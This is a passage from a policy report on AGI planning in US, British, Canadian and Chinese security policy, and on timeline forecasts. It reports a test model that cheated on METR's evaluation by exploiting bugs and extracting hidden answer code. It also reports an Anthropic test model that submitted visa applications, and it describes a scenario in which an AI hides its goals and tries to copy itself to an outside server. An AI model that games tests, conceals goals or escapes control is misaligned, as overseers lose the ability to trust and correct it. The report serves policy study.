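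Congress has been much more specific about autonomous weapons than about AGI. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving it. For 2027, the House version would require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping these weapons, and the Senate version is even more detailed. Lawmakers can write such rules because they know roughly what the weapons do and who gives the orders, whereas for AGI they have had to ask for a study first.

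Congress also supervises the work on current AI more closely than the steering committee's. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess the major AI systems it uses, with the assessments due on 1 January 2028. The department must brief Congress within 30 days of the team's main milestones, and the team continues until the end of 2030. The steering committee must give Congress only one report and ends on 31 December 2027.

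This arrangement could miss the Pentagon's first very powerful system, which might have only a few dozen users. The team has to assess only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and the definition excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues raise the same concern about the most advanced systems in general, and want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess them. If such a system appeared in 2028, the steering committee would no longer exist to consider it.

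The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 mainly covers the year ahead, too short a period for a planner deciding on equipment for 2031. The June memorandum may help by ordering more collection and analysis on foreign AI, but it doesn't require a long-range estimate like those American analysts once made of the Soviet bomb. Harrigan's database, with its dates for Chinese capabilities, would come closer to such an estimate.

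### The White House accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September 2026, the companies most likely to build AGI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would effectively police itself.

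On 4 October Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which covers AI in general despite its name. Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal that the group would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

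The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day clock, so the group has until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications; and "model control and accountability". The advisers can study all three without deciding when AGI will arrive. The third is closest to common fears about AGI, since it presumably includes what to do when a developer loses control of a model.

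Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force already had an incident to consider, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate efforts to fix a problem. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which people bypass a model's safeguards. But the members discussed no new laws or rules, and it is unclear what they could do to a company that did not report a problem.

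The reporting system could help officials learn sooner about models that companies keep for their own use. It would help more if companies also had to report a model's important new abilities before anything went wrong. Stan's account mentions "other issues" besides breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so the system might cover new abilities, though incident systems normally would not.

On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the same companies as in September, except that SpaceX, which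 owns xAI, replaces it. The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

Companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and each company will pay the firm that inspects it. The audits could still give the government some of its best information about unreleased models if the auditors can examine those models and the companies share the findings.

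The standards for internal controls are due the same day as the steering committee's report on AGI, and Michael is well placed to connect the two efforts. As Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, he has a seat on the committee by law, and he is also setting up the channel for the companies' incident reports. Section 1535 doesn't require the committee to consult AI companies, so unless someone makes that connection, its members could write the Pentagon's policy on AGI without hearing from anyone trying to build it.

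## How Britain, Canada, China and others treat AGI in security planning

The Pentagon's committee has to forecast AI's path before it can write an AGI policy. The British government has tried to avoid making such a forecast. In June 2026 its science office offered every department five scenarios for 2030 to plan against, and declined to estimate how likely any of them was. In Canada, a workshop that the government co-hosted led to a much blunter call to prepare for AGI within five years. China's national plans focus on spreading AI through the economy, and analysts disagree about whether Beijing is also trying to reach AGI first.

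### Britain's five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios the office drew up in 2023. The AI Security Institute and the technology ministry helped write it, and officials from the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office joined the workshops. The report isn't a statement of policy, but Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use it as a shared baseline so that defence and health officials, for example, don't plan for incompatible futures.

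For the original set, the office and more than 70 experts looked for questions about AI that were important and hard to answer. They settled on five and gave each two extreme but plausible answers for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team threw out the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and the stories but mostly kept the questions, which it calls critical uncertainties. The original five were how capable AI becomes, who controls the best models, whether AI stays controllable and out of malicious hands, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The office added a sixth, AI's effect on jobs, which had been part of the question about use. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six and groups the scenarios into three trajectories, in which AI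 progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Main security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Propaganda and frequent cyberattacks, mostly contained |
| Open Frontier | The same | Attackers outpace defenders, using models that anyone can download |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies agree on safety standards but struggle to check compliance |
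| Transformation Economy | The same | Mass unemployment and dependence on American systems |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and a leading system that resists control |

Whether AGI arrives in these scenarios depends on which of the office's definitions one uses. Its glossary describes AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, which AI reaches in three of the five scenarios. An annex cites Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI for a stricter definition, which covers any cognitive task a human can do. AI comes close to that only in the Take-Off scenario. In the annex, as in its 2023 paper, the office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the threshold.

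Even in the slow scenarios, AI is much better in 2030 than it was in mid-2026, but their description of it as limited at producing new insights already looks dated. Within six months of publication, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and AI does beat experts in such fields in the slow scenarios. It might still struggle to design an experiment or negotiate a treaty. But a planner who uses Slow Burn as the cautious baseline should probably assume more capable AI than it describes.

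In Take-Off, AI has automated AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Decades of scientific discovery happen in a few years. The leading American companies have partnered with their government, which gets each new system first. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access some months later, and the public gets access later still. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI industry. The resulting arms race is as tense as the Cold War, because even a small lead could allow one country to leave an adversary "blind and defenceless" through cyberattack.

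The leading system has also developed goals of its own during training, and it conceals them. People have given it control of critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss the warnings because they fear falling behind.

Take-Off therefore combines AI that outperforms experts with a failure of control and a race between two states, although any of these could occur without the others. A defence planner might want to test a plan against a rival that fully controls its expert-level AI, but none of the five scenarios covers that. The office says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so a department could write this variant itself.

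The office leaves out likelihoods because, it argues, nobody can resolve this kind of uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. The document still forecasts that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and that systems close to human level are likely in some strategically important fields within a few years.

Departments can test a policy against all five scenarios to see where it fails, and look for actions that help in several of them. They can also choose a future they would like and work backwards to the steps that lead there, or add a shock to a scenario. In one shock the office suggests, agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its uses. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, which makes it easier to see what a new policy would change.

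The health department has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, a judgement the science office had avoided, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and social care was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. A defence ministry that did the same would in effect be planning around AGI, at least as the glossary defines it.

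### What the British security agencies say

In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said MI5 also had to look ahead to autonomous AI that might "evade human oversight and control" (quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control). He added that he was not predicting the doom scenarios of science fiction films (Insurance Journal, 2025).

McCallum went further a year later, saying that human history had given us "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" (Constantin, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, 2026). That sounds more like superintelligence than AGI. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, to which specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency contribute. McCallum wants it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and to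 give the government a single assessment where departments might otherwise offer competing ones. AI now has a centre like those MI5 already runs for terrorism and state threats, whereas the American agencies mostly treat AI as something that shapes the threats from other actors.

Most of the dangers McCallum described are much nearer than AI that can outthink people. Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists cyberattacks, tailored propaganda, AI-enabled drones and would-be attackers who use AI for reconnaissance. His greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, whom Constantin quotes, thinks well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate worry, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. Attackers would still need materials,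 equipment and a means of delivery.

Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence service MI6, spoke in early December of "potentially catastrophic risks", according to SecurityWeek's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions. She also called for a global agreement, as the headline of CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026) records. The threats she named included some to critical infrastructure, encryption and human control, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*

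The National Cyber Security Centre has been more willing to forecast when AI will gain particular abilities. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. Officials can check and plan around a forecast like this without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

Britain's two large reviews of 2025 dealt mostly with more familiar uses of AI. The Strategic Defence Review called for the armed forces to use AI and autonomous systems much more, and to have a digital network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. The National Security Strategy, published later the same month, treated AI largely as a technology in which Britain should seek an advantage.

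### The national risk register

Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, shows which emergencies the government considers most serious. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the two documents exclude AI emergencies almost by design. The assessment requires a likelihood estimate for every risk, sets a two-year limit on emerging risks, and leaves out anything that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that makes other problems worse over time, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

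The two-year limit may be out of date, since Mengesha and colleagues cite sources from 2018 and 2021 for it. The likelihood rule also explains less than they suggest. They note that some forecasts put the risks from advanced AI well above the cut-off, so an official who accepted those forecasts could include an AI emergency under the existing rules. But other officials could just as reasonably reject the forecasts, and a register that ranks risks by likelihood has no good way to handle that disagreement.

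Mengesha and colleagues make the opposite criticism of the 2030 scenarios, which describe many possible worlds but not what the government should be able to do in them. The National Capabilities Assessment might connect the two. In 2026 the Cabinet Office and the science office used it to examine all 23 of Britain's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, but point out that no office is responsible for deciding which capabilities AI would require.

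In October 2026 the government announced work that would address part of this criticism. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are studying how to respond to such an incident. Ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and are looking at ways to identify and report near misses.

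These plans treat an AI emergency as something that could happen suddenly, but ministers have yet to work out the details with Parliament and the operators who would carry out the plans. The firmest commitment, which doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, is to expand two pilots that used advanced AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

### Watching more than the largest models

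Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, warned in April 2026 that a government that watches only the largest models could miss advances made elsewhere. Their report, which Horton describes in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (2026), identified 15 emerging approaches, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. They expect gains to come from combining these approaches more than from any single breakthrough or from scale alone. Access to large amounts of computing power would still separate the leading countries from the rest. AI could also speed up the search for new approaches by letting laboratories pursue many more lines of research at once.

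The Turing researchers want the government to create a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess AI for national security. They also recommend broader technical skills, secure places to test advanced systems, and faster adoption. MI5's new centre resembles the proposed team but has the narrower job of assessing threats, while the researchers also want someone to follow new technical methods before they become threats.

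If the Turing researchers are right, planners should be wary of any date for AGI that assumes present methods will continue. The science office's annex says AGI could come well after 2030 if it requires a fundamentally new approach, but its Slow Burn scenario warns that slower progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised later. Officials who saw language models stop improving might reasonably move staff to other work, and then miss the method that replaced those models.

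### The Canadian workshop

The most direct call to prepare for AGI comes from Canada, though not from its government. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa at a workshop hosted by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. In their summary of the workshop, *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must start preparing for AGI or superintelligence to arrive within five years. They accept that people can reasonably doubt this timeline, but think it would be imprudent to remain unprepared, given the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists. They add that AGI could be only one or two years away.

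Their five scenarios vary the speed of progress, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers lead the field. In one, AI stalls at about its present level. The British scenarios leave out this possibility, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it unlikely. In another, AI stops short of AGI but society becomes dangerously dependent on it. The remaining three involve superintelligence. If rival powers each control one, the main danger is a war fought at machine speed. If a single power controls the only one, that power could become a global tyranny, and if nobody can control it, human survival is at risk. Britain's Take-Off scenario combines these dangers, while the separate scenarios let planners study each one on its own.

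Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose their scenarios to expose neglected risks, so the large share involving superintelligence doesn't show how likely it is. Some of their recommendations also go far beyond preparation. They want to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, and they want arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers, neither of which Canada could achieve alone.

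Co-hosting the workshop does not mean that the Privy Council Office has adopted these recommendations. The summary states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a Canadian security agency, the Communications Security Establishment, for its 2024 work on how existing AI helps criminals and state-backed hackers.

### Is China racing to AGI?

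China's national plans emphasise putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The guidelines set a target penetration rate for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with AI much like today's.

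Chinese authorities have also addressed the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The national emergency plan that Beijing released in February 2025 lists AI safety among its risks, though this doesn't show that China has a detailed response ready. Critics say Britain's register does not include AI as a possible emergency.

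American analysts disagree about how much priority Beijing gives AGI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing towards it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that China was less preoccupied with AGI than Silicon Valley was, and more interested in using the AI it already had.

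China's position is hard to determine partly because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. The Communist Party's Politburo could have meant either when it used the term in April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, to call for attention to the technology. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say explicitly that they are pursuing AGI. A company's ambition is not a state plan, but the British science office calls these two companies "effectively public-private partnerships", which would make the difference smaller.

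Wide use of AI could also give China an alternative path to AGI, through systems that learn from the real world. Hannas, Chang and Chou, of Georgetown University, argue this in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), a study of a city that is putting AI into its industry, commerce and administration. If they are right, the AI Plus targets are weak evidence that Beijing has stayed out of the race.

The behaviour of Chinese developers, by contrast, suggests that their government does not expect AGI to bring a decisive advantage. They have regularly released models that anyone can download and that come close to the best closed ones, and a government that expected such an advantage would have good reason to stop this. A sudden end to open releases would therefore be worth an intelligence agency's attention, although a company might also close its models to make more money.

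The public evidence fits a Chinese national policy centred on using AI, alongside companies that want to build AGI, but it does not rule out a secret state programme. The British scenarios allow for both possibilities. In Slow Burn, China gains on the United States through its manufacturing and its ability to deploy AI at scale, while in Take-Off it is in an all-out race.

### What each approach asks of a forecast

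Of these approaches, the British risk register is the most demanding for forecasters, because they must give a likelihood that officials across government will accept. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's advice to prepare requires only agreement that AGI within five years is a serious possibility. Their proposal to block its development would need much stronger evidence, since it would mean giving up large benefits and persuading rivals to do the same.

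MI5's centre and the National Cyber Security Centre can work mainly from what AI does now and what it may do in the next year or two. This makes them less likely to waste effort on something that never arrives, but could leave them with little warning if AI improved suddenly. China's AI Plus targets depend on the judgement that AI of roughly the present kind will be worth the cost of deploying widely. If AGI came early, a country that had already deployed AI widely might benefit sooner, but it would also have more systems for a hostile or uncontrolled AI to attack.

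Planners can use the science office's scenarios without predicting when AGI will arrive, provided that the real future falls somewhere within the range they cover. The scenarios are useful for finding policies that would work in all five. But suppose the Ministry of Defence can fund only one of two measures, and one would help in Slow Burn while the other would help only in Take-Off. The ministry would then have to judge how likely Take-Off is by 2030, which the science office deliberately did not estimate.

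## How near AGI is, according to the forecasts

The second premise of the case for planning is that AGI may well come within about five years. Serious forecasters have given dates for AGI in almost every year from 2027 to the middle of the century. Some of this spread exists because forecasters often define AGI differently. But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Nobody has observed AGI arrive, so forecasters have to infer a date from measurements of other things.

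### Expert surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would reach various levels of ability. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A survey a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later. The 2023 answers are now dated, since researchers gave them in the year after ChatGPT's launch.

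Surveys are good at recording what AI researchers believe, but these researchers have no special practice at predicting dates. Their answers also depend on the wording of the question. People often give inconsistent answers when asked for the year by which AGI is as likely as not and for the chance of AGI by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of AGI stays the same.

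AI researchers have also badly underestimated progress in their own field. In another survey, in December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

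A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events). In April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts (Lee, 2026). The panel defined AGI as AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks for no more than five times the human cost.

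In most respects that is a lower bar than HLMI, which covers every task, yet LEAP's date is three years later than the one forecast in 2023. The two groups contain different people, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The LEAP panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, and some members may have changed their minds since.

### Prediction platforms

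On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can estimate when an event will happen. The site combines the estimates and scores them once the answer is known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price gives a rough probability of it. Users of either can respond to a new result the same day, while a survey may take years to be published.

Metaculus forecasts of AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. The forecasts have shifted this way even for versions of the question that require robotics. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put prediction markets' central estimates in the 2030s.

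Forecasting platforms work best when questions settle quickly and often, because users learn from their mistakes and the site can give more weight to those who forecast well. The question of when AGI will arrive settles only once, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. A platform also needs precise rules for deciding when AGI has arrived, and a system might satisfy them long before most officials would call it AGI.

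### Models based on computing power

Some researchers estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AGI, then work out when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, used quantities from biology, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, as guides to what a machine would need. Other models add the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues say that both models of this kind and the prediction markets now give central estimates in the 2030s.

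The trends behind these models are fairly well established. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a modeller who underestimates the computing power needed for AGI by a factor of ten will predict its arrival only about a year and a half too early, and a thousandfold underestimate will make the prediction about five years too early. But if growth slowed to a doubling each year, perhaps because developers ran short of money, chips or electricity, the thousandfold error would make the prediction ten years too early.

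The computing power needed for AGI is much less certain than the trends, because nobody has trained an AGI and measured what it took. It may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because if present methods can't produce AGI at any scale, a developer could reach the predicted amount and still not have AGI. Sarma and colleagues want outside experts to test these forecasting models as hard as they test climate and economic models.

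### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred tasks, and it pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete most of them and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

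This figure measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon can do only some two-hour jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, so an employee who knows the project would be quicker.

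The Government Office for Science cites a rise in the 50% horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI models complete half the time, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on METR's updated chart of November 2026, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

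The horizon has also been doubling faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it historically doubled about every 210 days, but took about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

Turning this into a forecast requires choosing a task length that would count as a milestone. If the milestone is a working year, or about 2,000 hours, a model that can do a 40-hour task is between five and six doublings away. It would get there in 2028 at the latest pace, or around the beginning of 2030 at the old pace of one doubling every 210 days. Both dates fall within the American spending plan that runs to 2032.

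The measurements behind this calculation are getting worse as the models improve. METR says its earlier set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it contains too few long tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 12-hour figure for February 2026 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The British figures imply a doubling about every three months if the true value was 12 hours, but every 3.6 months if it was 5.3 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, though it had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

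When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

The most important limitation of METR's measurements for forecasting AGI is the kind of work they cover. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. The models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring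 philosophical arguments.

Similarly, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR has seen exponential growth in other fields too, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A planner can therefore use the chart to estimate when AI will do year-long software projects, but it is much less useful for estimating when AI will match experts at most cognitive work.

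### Written scenarios

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project. According to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the story ends with superhuman agents that can take control from humanity.

Forecasters who write a story have to say how one development would lead to the next and commit to details that readers can check. In AI 2027, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was by then earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, according to Todd. But each added detail makes a story more vivid and less likely to come true as a whole.

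The date in the title came from the authors' modal forecast, the single most likely time for AGI to arrive. Many readers also mistook it for the median, the date by which the authors thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, so the median falls after the mode.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors on AI 2027 now revise their dates every quarter. Lee reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo expected an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company to arrive in 2028. The coauthors estimated in 2026 that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, what the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between the spring of 2028 and early 2029.

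Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier again. In late November 2026, he thought AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A planner who had adopted the April date would have had to change it within eight months.

### How well recent forecasts have done

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

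Todd's own forecasts, most of them made for LEAP in August 2025, were bolder than most of the panel's but still often too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
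| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be much closer to a high one than it looks.

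These results are good evidence that many experts have been too slow to expect new abilities, so LEAP's forecast of 2050 deserves some suspicion. They don't show when AGI will come, because nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet and most of the questions concerned tests or sales. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now, and those effects are more relevant than competition mathematics to definitions of AGI based on paid work. The misses may also share a cause, the faster progress since 2024. If progress slowed next year, many forecasters who now look slow might turn out to have been right about the 2030s.

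Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A separate comparison by Epoch AI was more favorable to forecasters, finding that the median forecast of how AI would score on a set of tests in 2025 was mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's largest errors were in forecasts for the end of 2026, so people may be able to forecast a year ahead tolerably well but not much further. If so, a five-year plan would depend on their least accurate forecasts.

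Past predictions also give reasons to doubt early dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and in 1988 Hans Moravec was confident that humanlike computers would arrive by around 2010. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. But these were leading researchers, and they were wrong by decades. Today's forecasters have far more data, though much of it concerns tests that may not measure what AGI requires.

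### The dispute over automated AI research

Some of the sharpest disagreement at the end of 2026 is about whether AI will soon take over improving AI. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed sides on this within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was moderately pessimistic about the short term. AI companies were then training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel reasoned that this would be wasted effort if the companies were close to a system that could learn on the job as people do.

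In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. According to Patel, models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and two years later a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

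Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

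Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far a feedback loop, in which each model helps to build a better one, could go with a fixed stock of computer chips. Kokotajlo thinks the loop would probably accelerate a great deal and soon remove other weaknesses, such as the large amount of data that models need to learn from. Erdil considers the evidence too weak to expect ten years of progress in six months.

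The best evidence so far comes from METR's three-month study at Anthropic, published in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop it from continuing. Anthropic reported that by August its Claude models led more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

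In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounded, though she calls this extrapolation naive. She works at METR but took no part in the study. METR also says much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

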